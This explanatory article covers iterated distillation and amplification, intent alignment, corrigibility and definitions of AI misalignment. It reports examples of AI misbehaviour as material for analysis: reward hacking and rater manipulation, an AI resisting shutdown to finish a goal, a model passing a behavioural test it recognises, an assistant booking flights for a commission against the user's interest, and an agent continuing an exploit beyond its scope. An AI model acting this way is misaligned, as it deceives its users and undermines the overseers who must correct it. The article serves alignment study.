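# Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Intent Alignment and Personal AI Proxies

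## The problem of supervising work that people cannot judge

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed way to train an artificial intelligence on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge. Paul Christiano developed it from about 2016, first at UC Berkeley and then at the AI company OpenAI. A person and copies of the current AI work as a team to supervise the training of the next AI, and the cycle repeats. Christiano's goal is an AI that tries to do what its principal (the person it should serve) wants, a property researchers call intent alignment. Related proposals would give each person an AI proxy, a system that predicts, imitates or represents them, to extend what they can do or oversee.

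Both lines of work respond to a difficulty in how machines learn. A training procedure improves a machine learning system by adjusting it in response to a training signal, a measure of how well the system has just done. An overseer, who may be a person alone or a person with AI help, has to supply that signal, and she can only reward work that she can recognise as good.

AI laboratories still face this problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for systems that match or exceed the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

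### Where a training signal comes from

Suppose a company wants an AI to review the security of a large computer network and write a report of several hundred pages on which weaknesses exist, how an attacker might combine them, and what to repair first. The experienced engineer who oversees the AI's training has a few days for each report and could not understand the whole network even in a year. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the security of a large network as an example of a task too complicated for a person to perform or to judge as a whole.

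The engineer could do the job herself many times while training adjusts the model to predict what she would do, which is called imitation learning. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes it as an apprentice policy copying an expert policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nobody has to define a good review, but the engineer has to be able to write one, and her time and attention limit how thoroughly she can review a network this size. A model that copies her faithfully is faster and cheaper than she is, but it finds only what she would have found.

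Reinforcement learning lets a supervisor train a model on some tasks that she could not demonstrate for it to imitate, because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. The model acts and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. In reward learning, a second model learns from people's ratings or comparisons and provides the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system trained this way, using non-experts' comparisons of pairs of short stretches of behaviour. The system solved Atari games and simulated robot locomotion tasks with human feedback on about 0.1% of its interactions with the environment.

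It does not extend to the security review. When the engineer compares two long reports, she can see which is clearer and whose findings hold up when she spot-checks a few of them, but she cannot see that both missed the route a competent attacker would take. Her ratings therefore reward the report that convinces her. Under light training, a convincing report and a good one may be nearly the same thing, but heavy optimisation produces reports that are convincing without being good. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) note that an agent that maximises customers' reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate customers into giving high ratings.

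The remaining option is an automatic score, which a program computes without human judgement. Examples include winning at Go and checking that a list of numbers is in order. For the review, the company could count the weaknesses that a scanning tool confirms. This is quick and cheap, but it rewards the model more for four hundred trivial misconfigurations than for one subtle chain of attack that the scanner cannot test. Simulated environments can produce cruder failures, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites agents that exploited a bug in the simulator. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

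In principle, the company could score the review more accurately by waiting and counting the break-ins. But that count would come years late, and if nobody happened to attack the network, it would be almost no evidence of the review's quality. Christiano and colleagues discuss the same obstacle in the 2018 paper with the example of designing a public transit system, where evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

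### Staying close to the person or going past her

Imitation and reinforcement learning fail in opposite ways, and the trade-off between them motivated IDA. Imitation keeps a model within the range of things the person would do. This lowers the risk that the model works towards something she would reject, but does not remove it, and it also keeps the model's ability near her own. Reinforcement learning on a simple score does not limit ability in this way. It can discover strategies that no person has thought of, but some of them will raise the score without helping to achieve what the person wanted. Using a score that is almost right only partly solves this problem, because the best possible result by that score may still be terrible by the person's own standards.

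The engineer could take an intermediate approach, rewarding each small step (scan this server next, read that configuration file) by how reasonable she finds it and never grading the outcome. This is still reinforcement learning, but it keeps the model close to her judgement, so it has most of the safety and most of the limits of imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what she wants from what she does. For tasks beyond her ability, it would have to predict what she would prefer without her cognitive limits. That requires a model of human thought, which Christiano and colleagues regard as extremely complex. They add that no amount of data could identify the right model, because nobody ever observes a person's true preferences directly.

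Board games show the limit of imitation because playing strength can be measured. Anthony and colleagues trained a neural network to copy a search program at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite edges of a board. After several rounds of extra data, the network won 87 of 162 games against the program. This made them about equal in strength, which is normally the most that copying achieves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to predict human experts' moves and let another learn by playing against itself. The self-taught network was worse at predicting expert moves but was the stronger player within 24 hours.

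Christiano's objection to accepting the cap and building only systems that stay close to human ability is about competition. In the slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asks for an aligned version of whatever AI actually works, which should be nearly as efficient as the original and remain so as the underlying techniques improve. If the aligned version costs much more or does much less, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, unaligned systems gain influence, and society faces a legal and political problem that gets harder as the shortfall grows. If this argument is right, a safe but mediocre assistant leaves most of the danger in place. Developers would need a way to exceed human ability without training on a simple score, and the closest working model came from game-playing programs.

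### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends imitation learning by repeatedly improving the expert. The apprentice is a neural network that picks moves quickly. The expert is a tree search, a slower program that explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches each of them. A new apprentice learns to predict the results of the search. It then guides the search towards promising moves, so the next round has a stronger expert to copy.

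In their Hex experiments, guiding the search with the trained network improved play far more than running a longer search. The guided search won 97% of games against the same search without the network, even though consulting the network halved its speed. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero uses the same loop on a larger scale. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of Go and no human games. A single network takes in the board position and puts out two things: *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a forecast of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new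 position, the network evaluates it. The number of visits to each move then yields a second set of probabilities, *π*, which usually picks much stronger moves than *p* does. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make this quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

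The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises differences between the network's immediate move probabilities and those produced by the slower search, which trains the network to approximate the search's results without searching. The third penalises large parameters to keep the network from memorising its training games, and the constant *c* sets the weight of this penalty.

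The network began with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four. Without search, the same network rated 3,055. It had not learned everything the search could do, so AlphaGo Zero still needed the slow search to play at full strength. A fast model trained on a slow process may likewise be unable to replace it.

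The AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 October 2017. On the same day Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post in which he called the program a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. AlphaGo Zero gets stronger by repeatedly applying an operation that improves its current policy. Christiano reasoned that if someone could find an operation that makes a policy more capable and also keeps it aligned, the same loop might yield a system both powerful and aligned. He thought that letting an already well-disposed policy think for longer might be such an operation, but that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not be, for the same reasons that simple scores are dangerous.

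The analogy fails in one respect, because Go has a rule that decides who won and open-ended work does not. Training uses the winner *z* of every game, so if the search starts to favour foolish moves, lost games correct it. Even two players who move at random produce a winner, as a commenter under Christiano's post observed. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. No rule decides which of two security reviews is better. IDA replaces the tree search with a person assisted by AI copies, so the goal exists only in how that person divides up the question and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this lack of an external objective the key difference between their method and expert iteration. The method could not apply to open-ended work if it needed such an objective, but without one, no final score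 exposes mistakes in the person's part of the loop.

### Origins of the proposal

Christiano had the central idea before AlphaGo Zero existed. In *Capability amplification*, a post of 2 October 2016, he rejected three ways of defining what a powerful AI should do: copy people, take actions that look good to people, or pursue a simple goal. He proposed instead to define a step that turns any policy into a better one, without defining "good". His example is a question-answering system that cannot determine whether table salt or sugar dissolves more readily in water. A person asks it how much of each will dissolve in a litre, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar dissolves more readily.

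Christiano was not confident that this would lead anywhere soon. In the post, he described the problem as less tractable than his other research questions and probably a poor choice for machine learning researchers. The January 2017 slides nonetheless sketch a training procedure in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The slides also list unsolved problems, including how the combined team can outperform the agent while remaining aligned. By October 2017, with AlphaGo Zero as a model, he thought the problem was tractable and could be studied with existing machine learning.

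The name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" came from a summary by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which described the scheme as alternating steps of distillation and amplification. The name was in use by early 2018. It appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's assessment of Christiano's approach, which he wrote on 16 March and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted in May (MIRI, 2018).

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published their paper in October 2018, using the shorter name iterated amplification for the method. OpenAI announced the work on 22 October and described it as an idea in its very early stages. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. No person took part in the training; a hand-written program split up the questions, a job the method assigns to a human. Christiano and colleagues said their results gave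 no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

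## What it means for an AI to try to do what someone wants

IDA has no final score for detecting mistakes, so its supporters have to name a property that each new AI should have and argue that training can preserve it. Christiano chose intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He called this definition extremely imprecise and expected later research to find a more precise concept behind it.

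### Trying, wanting and the operator

The word "trying" makes alignment a matter of motive. Christiano's example is a human assistant doing their best to help H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a harmful side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. They might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano would still call this assistant aligned. Teaching them everything about H would make them a better assistant but not more aligned.

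It is less clear what would count as a motive in a trained network. One candidate is the objective that training optimised, but Christiano thinks equating the two is a mistake. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. This matters for IDA because distillation trains a model to match its overseer, and a close match during training does not show what the finished model is trying to do.

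Christiano considered "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". It could mean what H would ask for now, or what H would ask for after hearing every relevant fact and argument. In the comments under the post, he said he meant an idealised version that is hard to define. He argued that the phrase is already a little idealised in ordinary English, because people would normally say that a helper made a mistake by not mentioning something that would completely change your mind about what you want. He sees making the phrase precise enough to guide an AI's behaviour as part of the alignment problem.

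H is the operator. The definition does not specify who the operator should be, whether their wishes deserve to be carried out, or what the AI owes to anyone else. The AI needs some minimum ability, because asking whether it is aligned with H may be meaningless if it cannot recognise H or communicate with them.

### Apples and oranges

The definition can be read *de dicto* or *de re*. On the de dicto reading, the AI aims to give H what H wants, whatever that is. On the de re reading, it aims at the particular thing that H in fact wants. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is not trying to do what H wants in the de re sense, because H wants oranges and A is trying to buy apples. A is trying to do what H wants in the de dicto sense, because it is buying apples only as a way of giving H what H wants. Christiano intends the de dicto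 reading and calls A's behaviour aligned. He grants that the de re reading is defensible, but says that it brings in many problems that are less urgent and probably need different techniques.

An AI that simply valued buying apples would make the same purchase. If H asked for oranges, an AI with the de dicto aim would change its plan, while the apple-buyer would have a reason to ignore the request or to keep H from finding out about the apples. The de dicto reading therefore allows for errors but rules out working against H.

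Trying to do what H wants also requires A to handle its own uncertainty as a good assistant would. Before going to the shop, A should decide whether to ask which fruit H prefers, based on how much the choice matters to H, how confident A is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. A can misjudge this too and still be aligned, for instance if it stays silent because it wrongly thinks it must not interrupt.

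An AI can be aligned under this definition and still be incompetent or make moral errors. It can also help H do something immoral, since the standard is what H wants. If H is wrong about what would be good for H, the AI may act on that mistake, depending on how far the reader idealises "wants".

In a comment under the post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, defended this way of dividing the problem. Researchers had usually split it into defining the right behaviour and then optimising for it, so that even a slight error in the definition could lead to very bad outcomes. Christiano instead separates motivation from competence. Shah pointed out that people seem to manage the motivation part. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not a person who knew how to derive the best possible behaviour for his goals. He also thought a well-motivated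 AI would make mistakes but be much less likely to cause human extinction. This seems right for everyday errors, but it is weaker for very powerful systems, because one of the errors on Christiano's own list, accidentally building an unaligned successor, could be as bad as a failure of motive.

### Corrigibility

An AI that is trying to do what H wants may have a slightly wrong idea of what that is. If it becomes very powerful before anyone notices, the error could grow with it. Christiano's protection against this is corrigibility, a concept that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced to AI and Robert Miles named. Other researchers often used the term for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off switch, but Christiano's June 2017 post *Corrigibility* uses it in the broadest possible sense. A corrigible AI helps its principal find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes. It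 keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify their preferences, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. It also helps ensure that their AI systems keep doing all this.

Christiano distinguishes two reasons why an AI might behave this way. An AI that shares its principal's long-term values might let her correct it because this serves those values. He considers this fragile, because if the AI's version of her values differs slightly from hers, the two become adversaries and the AI has a reason to prevent the correction. What he calls an act-based agent instead works from the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it be corrigible. It turns off when she presses the button because she prefers that at the moment. An AI needs only a rough model of a person to predict that she wants the button to work and does not want to be deceived.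 Christiano expects this prediction to become easier as AI systems become more capable.

An intent-aligned AI is therefore corrigible when its principal wants it to be, as most principals presumably would. Intent alignment alone does not guarantee corrigibility, because a principal could ask an AI to carry out a plan and ignore all her later instructions. An AI that did so would be aligned with her request but hard to correct.

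IDA needs corrigibility because the method repeats. In each round, the effective values of the person and the AI copies working together may differ slightly from the person's own. If IDA depended on copying her values exactly, these differences could accumulate until the final AI was pursuing different goals. A corrigible system would try to notice and correct the differences, since even an AI with an imperfect understanding of her preferences can tell that she would want that understanding to improve. Christiano compares exact copying to walking along a balance beam, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He wants corrigibility to be an inductive invariant, a property that holds in the next round whenever it holds in the current one, but whether it would be one is disputed.

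He did not have a formal definition of corrigibility. He put the chance at about even that there is a clean concept of it which people can state in advance and which matters for analysing AI systems. He also conceded that corrigibility learned from training data can fail in the usual ways machine learning does, so it cannot be the protection against those failures. Yudkowsky held that nobody should rely on a solution too complicated to write down and check.

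### Broader meanings of alignment

Before 2017, Christiano called his subject the AI control problem, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Control includes any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as locking it in a secure computer. Christiano switched to "alignment" after Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested it, and he used the word only for avoiding such a difference in preferences.

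Others were already using the word "alignment" more broadly. MIRI had described an aligned system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Arbital, a website with explanatory articles on AI, defined AI alignment as the whole research topic of building advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. Some researchers call this broader property outcome alignment, meaning that the AI's effects on the world are good, whatever its motives. This is closer to what people ultimately care about. The drawback is that almost any improvement in ability counts as progress, since an AI that predicts the world more accurately will tend to produce better outcomes.

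The phrase "intent alignment" causes confusion because the intent it refers to is the AI's. What H wants the AI to do can also be much narrower than H's goals. An employer may care deeply that her parents are well looked after and still not want her accountant to visit them. An AI doing her accounts would likewise be overstepping if it tried to advance all her goals, because she wants it to do only the accounts.

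Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised several objections in the comments under the 2018 post. One was that Christiano's definition moves some problems Dai considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they sound less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Another objection was that if someone wrote that they were cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, readers used to MIRI's meaning would think the person was optimistic about a much larger problem.

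Dai's most substantial objection was that well-motivated AIs could damage human values without meaning to. They might give people so much power so quickly that human moral development could not keep up, or invent irresistible new addictions. They might also sincerely try to help with a moral question and produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai thought this risk was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years.

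Christiano agreed that the problem was real and that a definition should not decide which research matters. He still wanted a separate word for it, because it seemed to need different methods and would exist to some extent without AI. He used a rough calculation to argue for working on alignment first. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years above one in three, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases, an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. He proposed calling the broad problem "beneficial AI" and the narrow one "alignment", which Dai said would suit him if everyone could agree to switch.

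Most of this disagreement was about names and priorities, but one part was substantive. Dai said that if a person has a mistaken idea of her own values and asks for something harmful, an AI that obeys her is aligned in Christiano's sense but not in MIRI's. Christiano replied that doing what H wants is itself an example of a beneficial goal, and that by "wants" he meant something close to what Dai called a person's true values. This narrows the gap only by extending "wants" beyond what a person asks for or believes she wants, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to compute these idealised wants.

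Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, examines that part of the definition more systematically. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things an AI could align with:

- Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do. King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, shows the danger of excessive literalism.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the person means. People can mean something irrational, misinformed or unethical, and very fast systems may face choices before anyone has formed an intention about them.
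- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them or get used to having little.
- Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. A well-informed and perfectly rational person may still want to hurt someone.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the person. Theft may be in someone's interest without being permissible.
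- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. Somebody has to choose the values.

Gabriel favours moral principles selected by a fair process, because they can leave room for personal direction while setting limits on it. He asks what should replace "what H wants" in Christiano's definition of intent alignment, while Christiano focuses on whether the AI is trying. An AI's sincere effort doesn't settle what it should try to do, and an AI can have excellent principles in its instructions without trying to follow them.

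The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has pointed out that the AI's motive for trying is also ambiguous. It might do what H wants because it gains from cooperating, as an employee works for wages, or because it shares H's values and wants the same things for their own sake. In Barnett's example, H could hire an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and it would do good work and spend its wages on paperclips. This kind of cooperation needs contracts, laws and opportunities for trade, but no agreement about values. Getting an AI to share H's values is much harder if, as many pessimists believe, small differences in values become disastrous once a powerful AI optimises for its own version.

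How reassuring this is depends on whether trade remains worthwhile between parties of very different ability. Barnett thinks it does, if AIs live under the same legal system as people and can own property. They would then have their own reasons to protect the rule of law, and seizing power would be riskier than earning money. As Barnett understands him, Yudkowsky thinks that AIs far more capable than people would not need to trade with them. The distinction matters for IDA because it affects corrigibility. An AI that cooperates for gain has a reason to accept correction only while it benefits from doing so, so it falls under the arrangement that Christiano considers fragile.

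### Testing what an AI is trying to do

A definition based on motive is of little practical use unless someone can find out a system's motives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that an observer can test. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed to follow from it too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so its destruction is a side effect that he foresees but does not intend.

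The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects that marks some variables as chance events, some as the agent's decisions and some as its utility, a number measuring how well things go for it. Suppose the agent follows policy *π*. It intends the outcome of a variable *Y* if there is an alternative policy *π′* for which

expected utility under *π* ≤ expected utility under *π′* with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*

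and if *Y* belongs to the smallest set of outcomes, in the smallest set of circumstances, for which this holds. Requiring the smallest set keeps out side effects such as Alice's car.

In one example, a recommendation algorithm gets utility 1 when a user watches and 0 otherwise. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and will watch anything that matches that preference or is addictive. Always showing addictive content earns 1. Always showing comedy earns 0.5 on average, but would also earn 1 if the user were guaranteed to watch, so the algorithm intends the user to watch. Suppose the user also sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot influence but which gives it an even higher score. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner counts only the best possible outcome as intended. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond,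 Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapted it for settings with several agents. Ward and colleagues point out that the earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

Under the newer definition, an agent also intends the steps necessary to reach its goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist, even if nobody gave it that aim. The definition links the formal work to corrigibility because it gives resistance to correction a precise meaning.

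Observers seldom know an AI's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test that checks whether the AI changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this test matches the first definition for an agent that maximises expected utility under every such guarantee and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

They apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In earlier experiments, one agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course and passed the test.

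Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on a few prompts as a demonstration. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended the user to get help. But the test can easily mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making C-4, an explosive, from French, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or that naming it changed how the model balanced being helpful against being harmless.

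A test for intent alignment would vary whether the AI's actions get H what H wants. A tester could tell an assistant that H already has fruit and see whether it still goes shopping, or change the evidence about H's tastes and see whether the shopping list changes to match. If the assistant adapted, that would be evidence that it has the de dicto aim of getting H whatever H wants. The evidence would not be conclusive, because an AI with some other goal could behave the same way if it recognised the test and had a reason to pass.

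Interpreting such results requires assumptions about what the AI believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) researchers can usually guess. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A chatbot that contradicts itself may take no other action that shows which statement it believes. Agents that write and run software leave more evidence, since their actions can conflict with their words.

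*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. If that is correct, "trying" may be only a convenient way of speaking about them. The behavioural test would still be useful, because it describes how a system responds when circumstances change, and an operator needs to know that whether or not the system has a mind.

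Recent experiments make it easier to separate understanding what a user wants from trying to do it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as understanding a user's intent if it gives the same spread of responses to differently worded requests with the same purpose, and a different spread when the purpose changes. Because this test checks only consistency, a model that understood every request and consistently acted against the user would pass it.

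*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied six models from four families using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. All six models represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, even when the message did not state it. Three of them still responded by default to the literal content. The experiment covered only one kind of intent, and the gap may partly reflect how readily each model offers feedback. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a model will act on what H wants once it has worked that out. Christiano's definition separates working out what H wants from acting on it, and a model could fail to act because it lacks either the ability or the motive.

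### Working definitions in safety research

Developers have to classify failures before the philosophical questions are settled, so they use working definitions. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, from Shah and colleagues, a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If it causes harm unknowingly, that is a mistake, and if a user deliberately directs it to cause harm, that is misuse. The division is useful in practice because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes, which involve no adversary, but are less reliable against a system that knowingly causes harm.

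Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. They include harm from a bias so deeply learned that it works like an instinct, and harm from a model that sincerely believes, because of its training, that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. The model need not try to hide anything, so there is no need to prove conscious deceit. But this broad usage blurs the line between motive and error on which Christiano's definition depends. For instance, a learned bias against one airline could be either a motive or an error.

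Whether an AI counts as aligned also depends on whose intent is the standard. Google DeepMind uses the developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An AI can therefore be aligned with one of these and misaligned with another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a much narrower standard in its experiments, counting a model as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Merely expressing a desire for more power does not count.

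Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from results. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and after an accident it is easy to describe almost any harm as unintended. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention beforehand, "misaligned" just means that something went wrong. Großmann would judge an action by what people could have known at the time, as negligence law does. This objection is stronger against outcome alignment than against Christiano's definition, which already excuses unforeseeable harm, but it does apply to anyone who idealises "what H wants" only after seeing the damage. Some recent working definitions avoid the problem by counting unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. They would cover the agent in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face that noted the exploit was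 outside its intended scope and continued.

### One wrong flight, three explanations

A traveller tells her AI assistant to book a flight to Portland on Friday. It books one to Portland, Oregon, and her meeting is in Portland, Maine. Consider three explanations:

- Misreading: all her earlier trips were to Oregon, so the assistant assumed that she meant Oregon and decided not to bother her with a question.
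- Commission: her calendar shows that she means Maine, and the assistant has registered this. But its training accidentally rewarded bookings that earn a commission, and only the Oregon flight pays one.
- Her own error: she believes that the meeting is in Oregon and means Oregon. The assistant has no way of knowing otherwise.

| Standard | Misreading | Commission | Her own error |
|---|---|---|---|
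| Intent alignment, de dicto | Aligned | Not aligned | Aligned |
| Intent alignment, de re | Not aligned | Not aligned | Depends on what "wants" means |
| Outcome alignment | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Instructions, taken literally | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Expressed intentions | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Revealed preferences | Probably passes | Fails | Passes |
| Informed preferences, or interests | Fails | Fails | Fails |
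| Intends that she end up in the wrong city | No | No | No |
| Knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | No, a mistake | Yes | No |

Gabriel's category of values is missing because the verdict depends on which moral principles someone has chosen, though few would excuse the commission.

The row on intending the wrong city may look odd in the commission case, because the assistant intends to earn the commission and stranding the traveller is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. A search for malicious intent would therefore find nothing. The behavioural test can still expose the problem if the tester guarantees the commission on both flights. If the assistant then chooses Maine, the commission was its reason for choosing Oregon.

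This assistant also resembles Barnett's hired AI when its pay and the principal's wishes conflict. As long as the flight she wanted paid the commission, the assistant would have served her perfectly, and she would have had no warning from her past bookings.

Whether booking a flight for its commission counts as misalignment also depends on who the principal is. If the developer had deliberately trained the assistant to favour flights that pay a commission, the booking would no longer go against the developer's intent, so it would not be misalignment under Google DeepMind's definition. Under Christiano's definition, the assistant would still be unaligned if H is the traveller, but if H is the developer, it would be doing what H wants.

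## The case for amplification: how the training loop works

Work that no person can judge needs an overseer that is more capable than any person and still wants what the principal wants. In IDA, the overseer is a person working with copies of the current AI. A manager with ten assistants gets more done than she or any one assistant would alone, and Christiano hopes the same will hold for this team.

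In symbols, the loop is

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is H working on a task with several copies of A[n]. The team is slow and expensive to consult, because each answer takes some of H's time and several runs of the model. Distill trains one fast model to do what the team does, or what the team approves of. This step usually loses some ability. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, treats this as bookkeeping: amplification raises ability by some amount *a*, distillation lowers it by *d*, and a round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*.

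### Inside one round

Christiano and colleagues built the loop for answering questions. In its simplest version, a round goes like this:

1. H receives a question, Q, from a large collection that the designers have prepared.
2. She thinks of a subquestion that would help her, and a copy of the current model answers it. She reads the answer before choosing her next subquestion.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, she writes her answer, A.
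4. The system records the whole exchange, including every subquestion and subanswer.
5. The next model trains on the pair (Q, A), learning to predict A from Q.

The next model never trains on the subquestions. It has to get from Q to A directly, and it may do so by a method unrelated to how H split the question. Christiano and colleagues want the model to have this freedom because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The drawback is that H's record of the steps does not show how the next model reaches its answers.

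H does not need to review all the material behind a question. She can look at small parts of it and ask the copies about the rest. In the security review, the engineer could ask about one server or one set of permissions at a time.

The loop can even start from a model that answers at random. At first, H gets nonsense answers to her subquestions, so she answers the easy questions unaided and ignores the rest. The model learns to copy those easy answers, which makes it slightly useful, so H's next answers are slightly better.

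### One question through two rounds

Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might split up a comparison of two transit designs. As an example of one branch, suppose H is a transport planner asking whether a tram line or a bus line would cost the city more over thirty years. A[0] imitates H working alone for fifteen minutes.

In the first round, H asks what each line would cost to build, what each would cost to maintain, and what the roadworks would cost local businesses. The copies of A[0] return the estimates she would have made herself in fifteen minutes. The maintenance estimate covers yearly servicing but leaves out the cost of replacing buses, which wear out sooner than trams. H adds up the figures, decides how much weight to give costs decades from now, and answers that the tram costs more.

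H also gets the maintenance question separately during the same round. She asks A[0] what kinds of maintenance costs there are, how long each vehicle lasts, and what similar cities have spent. A[0] can answer these questions well, and her combined answer includes the replacement buses. A[1] then trains on both of her answers, along with many others.

In the second round, H gets the original question again and asks the same three subquestions. A[1] now answers the maintenance question without splitting it, and includes the replacement buses in its estimate. H changes her answer to say that the bus line costs slightly more. A[2] trains on that answer and learns to immediately give a reply that took two layers of splitting to produce.

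If H had never answered the maintenance question separately in the first round, A[1] would have had no improved answer to learn from. The collection of questions therefore has to include subquestions as well as the questions people care about. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designers to build this collection.

Weighing distant downsides against immediate ones is partly a value judgement. The hope is that the model learns these judgements from H's answers while it learns to estimate the downsides.

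H's way of splitting a question only has to help a little. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that a human team could not do in parallel. Christiano and colleagues also expect fewer of the problems of human organisations, since each copy trains only to answer its question and a manager has no careers or rivalries to handle. This last advantage depends on training having produced copies that only answer the question, which is part of what the scheme is supposed to achieve.

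### A learned model of the person

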